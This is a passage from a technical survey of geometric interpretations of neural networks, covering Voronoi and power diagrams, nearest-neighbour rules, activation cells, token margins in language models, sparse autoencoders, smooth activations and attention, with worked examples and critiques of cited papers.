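2 exp(−ℓ² / 2σ²) / ‖s − t‖

where σ is a number that the user chooses. If σ is very small, almost all the weight goes to the closest face, and the method agrees with the nearest-neighbour rule. If σ is very large, each vote depends only on the distance to the example that the ray faces.

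The three-example data set shows how the answers can differ. At (0.95, 0), the nearest example is labeled minus. The table gives the votes for a very large σ, without the constant factor.

| Example | Class | Distance | Directions that face it | Directions ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | minus | 1.95 | 162° | 83.1 |
| (3, 0) | plus | 2.05 | 153° | 74.6 |
| (3, 4) | plus | 4.49 | 45° | 10.0 |

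The plus examples have 84.6 between them, so the prediction is plus.

Polianskii and Pokorny tested the method with 10,000 rays per input. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A random forest is a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Data | Voronoi boundary | Nearest neighbour | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog calls | 98.6 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
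| CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.4 | 35.4 | 49.5 |

The gain of 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 came without changing the examples or the distance measure. A nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore miss much of the information about a photograph's class in the arrangement of the training data.

The difference between the two highest scores, divided by their sum, also gives a measure of confidence. On the digits, accuracy was close to 100% where this measure exceeded 0.8 and about 50% where it was near zero. A researcher could also use it to check whether a network errs mostly on images surrounded by training data from several classes. Polianskii and Pokorny did not compare their scores with a network's predictions.

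Sastry's method also uses Voronoi cells, but it learns the positions of the sites and fits a linear function to each. It reached 98.2% accuracy on the digits with 722,200 parameters, enough for 460 cells. Because the cells are part of a trained model, they don't provide an independent reference.

### Nearest-neighbour rules built as networks

A ReLU network can come as close to a nearest-neighbour boundary as one likes. Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues (2026), in *Random Voronoi Networks*, build such networks directly from the training examples. The idea works because the difference between two squared distances is affine in the input p:

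‖p − t‖² − ‖p − s‖² = 2(s − t) · p + ‖t‖² − ‖s‖²

One neuron can therefore decide which of two examples is closer. For the minus example (−1, 0), the comparison with (3, 0) gives 8 − 8x, and the comparison with (3, 4) gives 24 − 8x − 8y. At (0.5, 3), the first is 4 and the second is −4, so this point is closer to the minus example than to (3, 0), but closest to (3, 4).

The second layer has one neuron per example, which switches on if the example wins all its comparisons. The third layer returns the class of that example. If each second-layer neuron also switches on when its example loses up to k − 1 comparisons, the network instead averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours.

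This exact version uses neurons that output only 0 or 1. With ReLU, the first layer measures how much an example loses each comparison by, and the example's second-layer neuron falls to zero as these losses add up to a threshold. The output is exact if the threshold is no larger than the gap between the two smallest squared distances. At (0.5, 3), this gap is 11.25 − 7.25 = 4. The gap shrinks to zero at the faces of the Voronoi cells, so a fixed threshold blurs the classes in a thin band around them.

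Even in a network built this way, activation cells differ from Voronoi cells. A first-layer wall follows a whole bisector, including the parts that are not faces of any Voronoi cell. In the example, the three bisectors cross at (1, 2) and cut the plane into six pieces, one for each ranking of the three training examples by distance, but there are only three Voronoi cells.

The exact network compares every example with every other one. For 60,000 digits, that would take about 3.6 billion neurons, so Verma and colleagues also try comparing each example with only a random selection of the others. If each of M examples is compared with H others chosen at random, the average number of second-layer neurons that switch on is Mk/(H + 1). With 1,000 examples, 99 comparisons each and k = 1, an average of ten neurons switch on, compared with one in the exact network.

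They then tested the layers as inputs to a linear model on a range of tabular datasets. The scores below are Elo ratings, which are higher for methods that beat the others more often.

| Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Linear model on comparisons and cells | 1142 |
| Linear model on comparisons | 1140 |
| Linear model on the raw data | 971 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours | 881 |
| Linear model on cells | 866 |

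The comparisons between pairs of examples were useful, but combining them into Voronoi cells lost most of the benefit. Each comparison can also be interpreted, because it belongs to two training examples. For several digits, Verma and colleagues show the comparison that contributed most to the prediction, and it often included an example of the predicted digit. Their classifier was 91% accurate, below the 96.9% that Polianskii and Pokorny report for plain nearest neighbours.

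These networks prove that the ReLU architecture allows nearest-neighbour behaviour, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces it, because the data fix their first two layers in advance.

### Boundaries where examples are sparse

We can also use hidden vectors to compare a trained network with its data. Schneider and Casanova (2025), in *Improving classifier decision boundaries and interpretability using nearest neighbors*, argue that decision boundaries usually run through regions with few training examples. The boundary's exact position then depends on those few examples, which increases the risk of overfitting.

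Schneider's *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (2023), an earlier version of the work, describes the experiments. The method finds the training images whose hidden vectors at a chosen layer are closest to that of a new image. It then takes a weighted average of the network's outputs for the new image and three neighbours, usually giving the new image's output a weight of 88%.

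For three networks trained on ImageNet, this changed only about 1% of predictions. The images whose predictions changed were farther from their neighbours than correctly classified images were, by 16% in one network but only 4% and 2% in the others. All three results support the claim about sparse regions, but two do so only weakly. Accuracy rose by at most 0.1 percentage points. If sparse data had badly misplaced the boundary, the neighbours should have corrected more mistakes.

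Schneider also tried giving the neighbours all the weight, for two smaller networks that he trained on photographs with 10 or 100 classes. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | Network alone | Neighbours alone |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, 10 classes | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| VGG-13, 10 classes | 81.6 | 79.9 |
| ResNet-10, 100 classes | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| VGG-13, 100 classes | 50.5 | 44.8 |

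The nearest hidden vectors predicted the class as well as the network's own output in ResNet-10, but less well in VGG-13. VGG-13's last layers must therefore use information that distances at the chosen layer do not capture.

The gain in accuracy depended on both the layer and the distance measure. For VGG-13 with 100 classes, the usual mixture raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points with hidden vectors from the fourth-last convolutional layer, but by only 0.3 with those just before the final layer. At the earlier layer, comparing vectors by direction raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while comparing them by straight-line distance raised it by 0.6.

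### Comparing a network with its training data

Agreement between a network and the nearest-neighbour rule is weak evidence that the network classifies inputs by their distance to training examples. If the rule is right on 96.9% of digits and a network on 98.2%, both are right on at least 95% of them, so they must agree on those. Even an identical boundary doesn't show that the two work the same way. The small network x − 1 + ReLU(y − 2) has exactly the nearest-neighbour boundary of the three examples, but it never calculates a distance.

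When the network and the nearest-neighbour rule disagree, closeness to an example under the chosen distance does not explain the network's prediction, but the network may still be right. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour rule on pixels is right for 35.4% of photographs and ResNet-10 for 85.2%, so they disagree on at least 49.8%. Most of that disagreement is due to a poor distance measure, since moving a striped shirt slightly to one side can change thousands of pixel values without changing what the photograph shows.

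High dimension makes the problem worse because distances become more alike. For two random points in a unit square, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 84% of its mean. For random points with 3,072 coordinates, the number in a CIFAR-10 photograph, it is only 2%. Distances between real photographs vary more because photographs are far from random, but a small change in the distance measure can still change which example is nearest.

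Measuring distance between hidden vectors instead of pixels raises nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.4% to 85.3%. But these vectors come from the network under study, so retraining it changes the reference. Near the output, the network has already grouped each class together, so agreement is almost guaranteed, while distances near the input have much the same faults as pixel distance. The result of a comparison at only one layer may therefore depend more on the choice of layer than on the boundary.

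A more telling test is to take inputs that the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies and check whether the network makes the same mistakes more often than expected by chance. Another is to remove the nearest example, retrain the network and see whether its prediction changes. In the three-example data set, removing (3, 4) changes the nearest-neighbour prediction at (0.5, 3) from plus to minus. If the predictions of retrained networks usually changed in the same way, the nearby example would be part of the cause of the original prediction. Schneider points out that his method does not measure this kind of influence.

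## Power diagrams defined by a layer's weights

The weights of a network's last layer define one site per class. The layer assigns a hidden vector to the class whose site is nearest, after subtracting a site-specific offset from each squared distance. Unlike training examples, these sites are part of the network and move when training changes the weights. The algebra is correct, but researchers have drawn some incorrect conclusions from it about language models.

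### From the highest logit to the nearest site

Suppose class j has the logit w_j · z + b_j, where z is the hidden vector. Put a site at w_j/2 and expand its squared distance from z:

‖z − w_j/2‖² = ‖z‖² − w_j · z + ‖w_j‖²/4

Subtracting b_j + ‖w_j‖²/4 from both sides gives

‖z − w_j/2‖² − (b_j + ‖w_j‖²/4) = ‖z‖² − (w_j · z + b_j)

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the class with the smallest value on the left has the highest logit. The cells therefore form a power diagram in which class j has a head start of b_j + ‖w_j‖²/4. Geometers call this number the site's weight, but "head start" avoids confusion with the network's weights.

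Ma and Wolfinger use this form for language models. Balestriero and colleagues instead put the site at w_j and subtract 2b_j + ‖w_j‖² from the squared distance between z and the site. The cells are the same because the result is ‖z‖² minus twice the logit, and ‖z‖² is the same for every j.

For example, let w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (1, 0), with no biases. The logits are 2z₁ and z₁, so class 1 has the larger logit wherever z₁ is positive.

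| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Site | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Head start | 1 | 0.25 |
| Squared distance from (0.2, 0) | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| After the head start | −0.36 | −0.16 |

Class 2 has the nearer site, but class 1 wins because its head start is larger. Even the site of class 2 lies in the cell of class 1. This cannot happen in a Voronoi diagram, where every site lies in its own cell.

A site in a power diagram can also have no cell. If a third class has the vector (1.5, 0), its logit always lies between the other two, so it is never strictly the largest. Without biases, the same is true of any class whose vector is a weighted average of other classes' vectors.

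The cells do not determine where the sites are. Adding the same vector to every w_j moves all the sites without changing any prediction or probability. Anyone who interprets a site's position therefore needs a reason to prefer it to other positions that give the same cells.

### A site for every activation pattern

Hidden layers have no classes, but Balestriero and colleagues show that activation patterns can take their place. The total of w_k · x + b_k over a set of neurons is largest when the set contains exactly the neurons for which this value is positive, which are the ones that ReLU switches on. The pattern that occurs is therefore the one with the highest total, and each pattern behaves like a class whose vector and bias are the sums of its active neurons' weight vectors and biases.

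The first layer of the small network F(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 has the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases. With sites placed as Balestriero and colleagues place them, the input (2, −1) gives these values:

| Neurons that are on | Site | Head start | Squared distance minus head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 1) | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| only the first | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| only the second | (0, 1) | 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
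| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

The pattern with only the first neuron on has the smallest value, as expected. In a plain Voronoi diagram of the same four sites, the walls would be at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.5 instead of on the axes.

A layer of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns but only n weight vectors, so its sites cannot move independently. Changing one neuron's weights moves the site of every pattern in which that neuron is on, which is half of the 2ⁿ possible patterns. Finding the cell that contains an input takes only n sign checks, rather than a comparison of up to 2ⁿ distances.

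Later layers subdivide these cells. Substituting the affine map of a first-layer cell, Ax + c, into the second layer's sums gives a power diagram over the original inputs, which applies only inside that cell. A second-layer site μ moves to Aᵀμ, and its head start changes too. (The general theorem prints this head start with the wrong sign for the paper's own definition.)

In the network G(x) = ReLU(F(x)), the second-layer neuron has two sites. The "off" site is always at the origin, with no head start. Where both first-layer neurons are on, the "on" site is at (1, 1), also with no head start, and the wall between the two sites is x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where only the first neuron is on, the "on" site is at (1, 0) with a head start of −1, and the wall is x₁ = 1. The neuron's own equation gives the same pieces of wall.

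Balestriero and colleagues show how to compute the site for any input by adding up the gradients of a layer's outputs. The same calculation produces saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect an output. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the sites moved away from their cells with depth, so a site in a late layer is a poor prototype for interpreting its cell. The cells also did not group similar images, since no cell in the standard networks they tested contained more than one image, before or after training.

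Restricting the weights can make the cells easier to interpret. If each neuron in the first layer depends on only one input, the layer's cell boundaries are parallel to the axes, and each cell is a box that gives a range for every input. However, the first layer then cannot combine inputs.

### When token cells are Voronoi cells

If all the site weights in a power diagram are equal, they cancel, and the diagram is the ordinary Voronoi diagram of its sites. Without biases, the site weights are equal only if the token vectors have equal length, a condition missing from the formal definition in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*.

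In the two-class example, the Voronoi boundary between (2, 0) and (1, 0) is at z₁ = 1.5, while the logits tie at z₁ = 0. The Voronoi definition therefore assigns the wrong token to every hidden vector between these lines. Without biases, the tokens' cells under the logits are cones with their tips at the origin, which Voronoi cells around vectors of different lengths generally are not.

If the vectors have equal lengths, a plain Voronoi diagram can describe the cells, but this is sometimes possible with unequal lengths too. Adding (−1.5, 0) to both vectors in the example gives (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Their Voronoi boundary is the correct one, z₁ = 0, but they are no longer the model's token vectors.

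Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, reports that token vectors in the language model Qwen3.5-4B-Base have nearly equal lengths, with a standard deviation below 5% of the mean. The nearest-vector rule picks the token with the highest w · z − ‖w‖²/2, so whether this is also the token with the highest w · z can depend on the absolute lengths as well as their relative spread. For two tokens with lengths of 1 and 1.05, the ‖w‖²/2 term differs by about 0.05, so it can reverse only near-ties. For lengths of 10 and 10.5, it differs by about 5, which is more than the top token's lead in over 90% of this model's predictions.

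### How close tokens come to a tie

That lead, the highest logit minus the second highest, is the margin. With a margin of m, the top token is e^m times as probable as the runner-up, so a margin of 0.5 makes it 1.65 times as probable. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* measured margins in six models on passages from Wikipedia, using about 1,800 hidden vectors per model. Brett repeated the measurement for Qwen at 256,577 positions in text from the same collection. Both calculated the margins from logits, so the faulty definition does not affect these measurements.

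| Model | Parameters | Median margin | Share below 0.5 | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.487 | 51.2% | 0.041 |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 0.536 | 46.8% | 0.050 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.507 | 49.4% | 0.048 |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 0.555 | 44.7% | 0.047 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 0.641 | 39.5% | 0.055 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.586 | 43.2% | 0.047 |
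| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 4.2 billion | 1.030 | 30.0% | 0.065 |

Larger models generally had larger margins, but the 5th percentile changed much less than the median in absolute terms. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* attributes this to language itself, since many sentences have several good continuations and no model can determine which one the writer chose. Brett suggests that Qwen resolves some cases that the smaller models could not.

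Brett also found that the margins took only 223 different values in the model's usual 16-bit arithmetic. Recalculating the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic gave 238,399 different values.

Both papers present a scaling law as their main confirmation of the geometry, but almost any smooth distribution of margins would produce the same law. For small ε, the share of hidden vectors with a margin below ε should grow in proportion to ε. If margins just above zero are about equally common, doubling ε doubles this share, whatever shape the cells have. The fitted exponents were between 0.87 and 1.12 for the six models and 0.91 for Qwen, close to the predicted value of 1.

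*Latent Semantic Manifolds* also treats the margin as a distance to the boundary, but does not divide it by the length of the difference between the two token vectors. If the top token leads the runner-up by 1 and their vectors differ by 0.5, the hyperplane where they tie is 2 units away. If a third token trails the top token by 1.5 and their vectors differ by 3, the hyperplane where they tie is 0.5 units away. The runner-up therefore need not be the token across the nearest boundary.

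Margins do predict mistakes. The table shows how often Qwen's top token was the actual next token in Brett's data.

| Margin | Positions | Top token correct |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 77,000 | 21.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 49,000 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 56,000 | 46.6% |
| 2 to 5 | 53,000 | 78.1% |
| above 5 | 21,000 | 99.3% |

This is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a prediction, but it takes only two logits. The power diagram contributes nothing to it.

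Brett then tried to widen the margins with 200 steps of further training. One method directly increased small margins. The other increased the Fisher distance between the leading tokens, which measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to a change from one token's direction to another's. Each run added one of these objectives, multiplied by a strength coefficient, to the usual next-token prediction objective.

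| Method | Strength | Median margin | Wrong predictions corrected | Right predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 1.288 | 16,358 | 5,716 |
| Direct | 0.3 | 1.571 | 16,680 | 7,910 |
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.932 | 16,719 | 39,108 |
| Fisher | 0.15 | 1.174 | 16,195 | 5,317 |
| Fisher | 0.6 | 1.317 | 16,327 | 5,356 |
| Fisher | 2.0 | 1.630 | 15,350 | 5,842 |

The added goals clearly widened the margins, since greater strength gave wider margins with both methods. Brett also concludes that about 16,300 mistakes lay close enough to a better cell for geometry alone to correct them. The evidence for this is weak, because every run trained on the same text that Brett later used to count corrections, with the correct next tokens as labels, and no run left out the added goal. The table shows about the same number of corrections for every method and strength, as would be expected if ordinary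 training made most of them.

The kind of token that improved also fits this explanation. With the Fisher method at a strength of 0.6, punctuation, spaces and symbols made up 65.9% of the net gain, and a model can quickly learn a text's formatting from the text itself. The wider margins left the average score on six separate benchmarks unchanged at 0.632.

All these margins concern a single token. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang and colleagues treat whole replies as the classes. They define a surface whose height is zero at prompts where the two most probable replies tie, and they estimate it from a limited number of sampled replies. A power diagram of token vectors cannot directly give the boundary between replies, because each new token changes the hidden vector used to choose the next one.

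### Concepts as cells

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one cell of the unembedding layer. The concept "dog" is the cell of the token "dog", and a category such as "pet" is the union of the cells for "dog", "cat", "bird" and so on. They also use a method called the Geometric Lens to assign concepts to hidden vectors in earlier layers.

The definition is exact, and anyone can check which cell a hidden vector is in. The cells divide hidden vectors by the word the model would output next, which can differ from what the text is about. For example, the cell for "dog" contains the hidden vectors after which the model would output "dog". Once the model has processed "dog", its hidden vector is more likely to be in the cell of a word that could follow, such as "barked".

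Tokens and concepts do not match one to one. "Paris" with a space in front and "Paris" without one are different tokens, so the city has two cells. Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge the opposite problem, that the token "dog" can also be part of "dogma". A concept with no single-token name has no cell of its own.

Any two cells lie on opposite sides of the hyperplane where their logits tie. A hyperplane may not separate two categories, because each is a union of cells and can have a complicated shape. Ma and Wolfinger give a test for separating categories, which a standard optimisation program can run, but it requires a gap of positive width between them. In a model without biases, every non-empty cell reaches the origin, so there is never a gap, and even the two half-planes of the earlier example fail the test.

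Their experiment trains a linear classifier instead of using this test. It represents each token by a single point, and the classifier learns to distinguish, for instance, 40 animals from 40 plants. The table gives the percentage of errors on words left out of training, averaged over 500 runs. The experiment compares whitened token vectors, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction, with final hidden vectors.

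| Task and model | Whitened token vectors | Hidden vectors | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or plants, Phi-2 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Animals or plants, Gemma-2-2B | 8.7 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| Animals or plants, Pythia-70M | 16.7 | 19.6 | 17.9 |
| Animals or plants, Gemma-3-270M | 10.1 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| Events or cognition, Phi-2 | 21.3 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Events or cognition, Gemma-2-2B | 21.8 | 22.6 | 20.6 |
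| Events or cognition, Pythia-70M | 24.1 | 25.1 | 19.3 |
| Events or cognition, Gemma-3-270M | 23.7 | 24.2 | 19.8 |

The cells did best on the abstract words in all four models, but on animals and plants only in Phi-2. Ma and Wolfinger credit the head starts for the improvement. They include the head start by lifting each site into one extra dimension, to a height equal to the site's squared length minus its head start. Substituting the formulas gives

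‖w/2‖² − (b + ‖w‖²/4) = −b

The height is the bias with its sign reversed. Ma and Wolfinger note that most current language models have no biases. In those models the height is zero for every token, so the lifted point contains the same information as the token vector. The height therefore cannot explain an improvement in these models, but the lack of whitening might.

### A test for containment

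Concepts often form hierarchies, with "animal" above "dog" and "dog" above "puppy". To find them, Ma and Wolfinger define a domination score of token j over token k:

score(j over k) = head start of j − head start of k − ‖site of j − site of k‖²

The paper states as a theorem that if this score is positive, the cell of k lies inside the cell of j. The theorem is false because in the two-class example, the score of class 1 over class 2 is positive (1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5), but the cells are opposite half-planes, so neither contains the other. The theorem also conflicts with the paper's definition of a power diagram, in which different cells never overlap.

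The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Ma and Wolfinger compare the power distances for j and k at the site of k, where the power distance for k is lowest. If the one for j is lower still, they conclude that it is lower everywhere. But the two power distances change at different rates away from that site. In the example, class 1 has the lower power distance at the site of class 2, but at (−1, 0) the power distances are 3 for class 1 and 2 for class 2. A positive score proves only that the site of k is on j's side of the boundary between j and k.

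The score also changes when the sites move and the cells stay the same. Adding (−4, 0) to both vectors shifts the sites by (−2, 0), to (−1, 0) and (−1.5, 0), with head starts of 1 and 2.25. The score of class 1 over class 2 becomes 1 − 2.25 − 0.25 = −1.5, and the score of class 2 over class 1 becomes 1, so two models with the same predictions and probabilities can have opposite hierarchies.

Comparing the two directions shows what decides which token comes out on top. Without biases,

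score(j over k) − score(k over j) = (‖w_j‖² − ‖w_k‖²)/2

so the token with the longer vector always has the higher score. Training might give general words longer vectors than specific ones, in which case the score could still detect real hierarchies. That would be a fact about the lengths of token vectors, which researchers could test directly, without any cell containing another.

There is some evidence that the score detects related words. In Phi-2, it placed "puppy" and "barking" below "Dogs", and "Pets" and "Animals" above it, while distance alone could not separate the two groups. In a larger test, Ma and Wolfinger counted a word such as "dog" as correctly placed if "animal" scored higher over it than over random tokens on average. The table gives the percentage of words placed correctly.

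| Model | Animal | Plant | Event | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 73 | 88 | 72 | 59 |
| Pythia-70M | 92 | 90 | 56 | 45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57 | 61 | 75 | 65 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 96 | 95 | 98 | 95 |

The random controls scored between 46% and 58%, and the method beat its control in 14 of the 16 cases. But a measure of relatedness alone could also pass this test, because "dog" is more closely related to "animal" than a random token is. A test of hierarchy would check whether "animal" scores higher over "dog" than "dog" does over "animal".

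The competing method did little better than chance, but the comparison was hardly fair. The method needs a list of attributes, such as "can fly". Its author had not published that list, so Ma and Wolfinger substituted the main directions in which the token vectors vary.

### Sparse autoencoders and shared directions

A TopK sparse autoencoder also selects by comparing scores, but it keeps several features instead of one. It gives each feature i a score w_i · x + b_i, where x is the hidden vector, and sets all but the K highest scores to zero. It then reconstructs the hidden vector by adding the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score.

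*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) proves that the inputs with the same K active features form a cell of a Kth-order power diagram. In this diagram, two points share a cell if the same K sites are nearest to both after accounting for each site's head start. The identity for logits explains this result, because a higher score always means a smaller distance after the head start.

These cells also form an ordinary power diagram with one site for each possible set of K features. The K features with the highest scores are the set with the highest average score, so each set behaves like a class whose vector is the average of its features' vectors. Balestriero and colleagues make the same kind of argument for ReLU layers, using sums instead of averages.

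Some power diagrams cannot come from a TopK autoencoder. With four features and K = 2, the six sites must be the midpoints between each pair of four points. The corners of a regular hexagon meet this condition when the four points are the corners and centre of an equilateral triangle, although Budd and colleagues say they cannot. Six sites without the hexagon's symmetry would make a better counterexample.

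With 16,000 features and K = 50, there are more than 10^145 possible cells, one for each set of 50 active features, so a person has to interpret the features rather than the cells. This is possible only because a feature keeps the same direction in every cell where it is active.

Budd and colleagues show that a sparse autoencoder gives up some accuracy so that its features can keep their meaning from cell to cell. For given cells and a given number of directions in each, an autoencoder that could use a different affine map in every cell would be most accurate if it started from the average of each cell's data and added the directions in which that data varies most. But the first number in its code might then stand for unrelated things in different cells.

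They illustrated this with 100 points in three clusters on a plane. The sparse autoencoders reconstructed the points more accurately than a method that replaced each point with its cluster's average, but less accurately than one that also used the best local direction for each cluster. The regions that Shafran and colleagues fitted to language models resemble the clusters in this last method, since each has its own centre and local directions.

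Another difficulty is that the reconstruction jumps at the cell walls, even though the input hardly changes. At a wall, two features swap places at rank K, so one drops out and the other enters at the same score. A ReLU autoencoder avoids the jump because a feature's score falls to zero before the feature switches off.

A shared direction allows a feature to have one consistent meaning, but does not guarantee it. Budd and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders found features in a language model with random weights. An automatic test rated these features about as interpretable as those from a trained model.

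## Smooth activations and attention layers

Most current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU in their MLP blocks, and have attention and normalisation layers between the blocks. None of these is piecewise affine, so such a model has no exact activation cells. Cells can still be a useful approximation in some layers, but a poor one in others.

### Walls that fade

GPT-2 uses the activation function GELU, defined by

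GELU(u) = u · Φ(u)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution is below u. ReLU multiplies u by either 0 or 1, while GELU multiplies it by something in between. The two functions differ by |u| · Φ(−|u|), which is never more than about 0.17.

| Size of u | Difference in value | Difference in slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.170 | 0.00 |
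| 1.5 | 0.100 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

Sharp cells describe the layer well if most neurons receive sums larger than 3 or smaller than −3, but badly if many sums are near zero. This especially affects explanations that rely on slopes, because the smooth activation and its piecewise-affine counterpart have the same value at zero but differ most in slope there.

With GELU in place of ReLU, the small network becomes GELU(x₁) + GELU(x₂) − 1, and its decision boundary is curved. It crosses the diagonal at about (0.67, 0.67) instead of (0.5, 0.5). Where the ReLU boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1, the GELU boundary bulges out to x₁ ≈ 1.30 at x₂ = −0.75, then returns to about 1.14 as x₂ decreases further. The bulge appears because GELU(−0.75) is about −0.17, so a neuron that seems to be off still lowers the output.

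The error also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. With GELU, the same rescaling makes the neuron's largest possible deviation from ReLU ten times smaller. Two networks that compute the same function with ReLU can therefore compute different functions with GELU, and perhaps only one of them is close to piecewise affine.

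Researchers can still call a GELU neuron "on" above some threshold, as Balogh did with an output of 0.1, and they can still measure local complexity by counting changes of sign. But the function doesn't change abruptly at the threshold. This smoothness has the advantage that the explanation no longer changes suddenly at a wall. At (1.2, 0.01) and (1.2, −0.01), the ReLU network gives x₂ weights of 1 and 0, while the GELU network's slopes are about 0.51 and 0.49. The disadvantage is that no single explanation holds exactly throughout a region.

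### Belonging to several cells at once

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, keep the cells and make membership a matter of degree. ReLU chooses the larger of two affine functions, 0 and u. Their soft version gives each function a probability and takes the average. The probability of u is

e^u / (e^0 + e^u) = sigmoid(u)

so the average is u · sigmoid(u), a smooth activation function that researchers already used under the name sigmoid gated linear unit.

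The probabilities come from a model in which every input is a noisy copy of one of two centres. An input far from the wall can be assigned to one centre with near certainty, while an input on the wall is equally likely to have come from either. As the noise shrinks to zero, the probabilities become 0 or 1 and the activation becomes ReLU. Balestriero and Baraniuk also add a parameter β, between 0 and 1, that controls how sharp the probabilities are. At β = 0.5 the result is u · sigmoid(u), near 1 it approaches ReLU, and near 0 it approaches the straight line u/2. This family is the activation function Swish, which other researchers had found by experiment. GELU also multiplies u by a probability, Φ(u).

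For the small network at (3, 0.01), the sigmoid version gives these memberships:

| Neurons that are on | Membership | Affine map's output |
|---|---|---|
| both | 47.9% | 2.01 |
| only the first | 47.4% | 2.00 |
| only the second | 2.4% | −0.99 |
| neither | 2.4% | −1.00 |

The weighted average is 1.86, which is exactly the output of the smooth network. The memberships also show that the input is close to the wall between the first two cells, which an ordinary activation pattern does not. Balestriero and Baraniuk consider this one of the main benefits of the soft version.

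However, every input now belongs to every cell to some degree. An MLP block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons and so 2^3,072 possible on/off patterns, and the exact description averages over all of them. A readable explanation has to keep only the most likely pattern, which brings back the sharp cell and its error.

### Straight pieces for a given data set

Ma and Wolfinger instead replace each smooth activation function with a small ReLU network. With enough linear pieces, such a network can approximate GELU as closely as desired. They require the outputs of the original and the replacement to differ by less than a chosen ε, but only on a given data set, because real text occupies only part of the input space.

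Replacing a smooth activation with a piecewise-affine one gives a model with exact cells, but they are not the cells of the original model. If we approximate GELU by joining points on its curve that are 0.1 apart, the error is at most about 0.001. Shifting all the points by 0.05 keeps the same error bound but moves every neuron's walls. Both replacements are equally good, so we have no reason to treat either set of walls as the correct one.

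The size of the cells also depends on ε. Making the approximation a hundred times more accurate requires about ten times as many walls per neuron, which produces different, smaller cells. In a ReLU network, a more careful calculation only locates the same cells more precisely.

Ma and Wolfinger say that a small enough ε preserves the predicted class of every example in the data set. This is true if no example is an exact tie, but ε may have to be very small. In Brett's measurements of Qwen, the top token led the runner-up by less than 0.065 in 5% of cases. To guarantee those predictions, the replacement would have to get each logit right to within about 0.03. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs between the examples, and an explanation has to predict the effects of changes there.

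A transformer can avoid this problem by using ReLU. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studies a small transformer whose MLP blocks have ReLU neurons and no biases, so each block has exact cells. In a sample of 220,738 inputs to the blocks, the first block produced 67,313 activation patterns and the second 145,834. Each pattern had an average of about three inputs in the first block and one and a half in the second, so most cells covered very few of the sampled inputs.

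### Attention as a choice between tokens

An attention layer lets a token's hidden vector draw on the hidden vectors of other tokens. It multiplies each hidden vector by three tables of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query with all the available keys and averages the values:

output = sum over tokens j of p_j · v_j

where the weights p_j are the softmax of the scores q · k_j / τ. The temperature τ sets how sharply the layer chooses. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest score.

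Suppose there are two tokens, with keys 1 and −1 and values equal to their keys. The output is then

(e^(q/τ) − e^(−q/τ)) / (e^(q/τ) + e^(−q/τ)) = tanh(q/τ)

| Query | Output at τ = 1 | Output at τ = 0.1 | Output as τ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1 |

For negative queries the signs are reversed. The curve has no straight piece at any positive temperature and becomes a step from −1 to 1 only in the limit of zero temperature. A ReLU layer is continuous across its walls and changes only in slope, whereas sharp attention here has zero slope on both sides and a jump in between.

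Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, work out the general case. With the keys fixed, sharp attention divides the space of queries into a power diagram with one cell per token. Each token's site is its key, and its weight in the diagram is the key's squared length. The algebra is the same as for the cells of an unembedding layer without biases. Within each cell, the output is constant and equals that token's value. If all keys have the same length, the power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

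Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the token with the largest weight is the same at every temperature. In this sense the diagram is exact even for ordinary attention. But the winner's value may be a poor guide to the output. If the winner's score q · k leads every other by at least δ, Su and Liu prove that

distance from output to winner's value ≤ D · (N − 1) · e^(−δ/τ)

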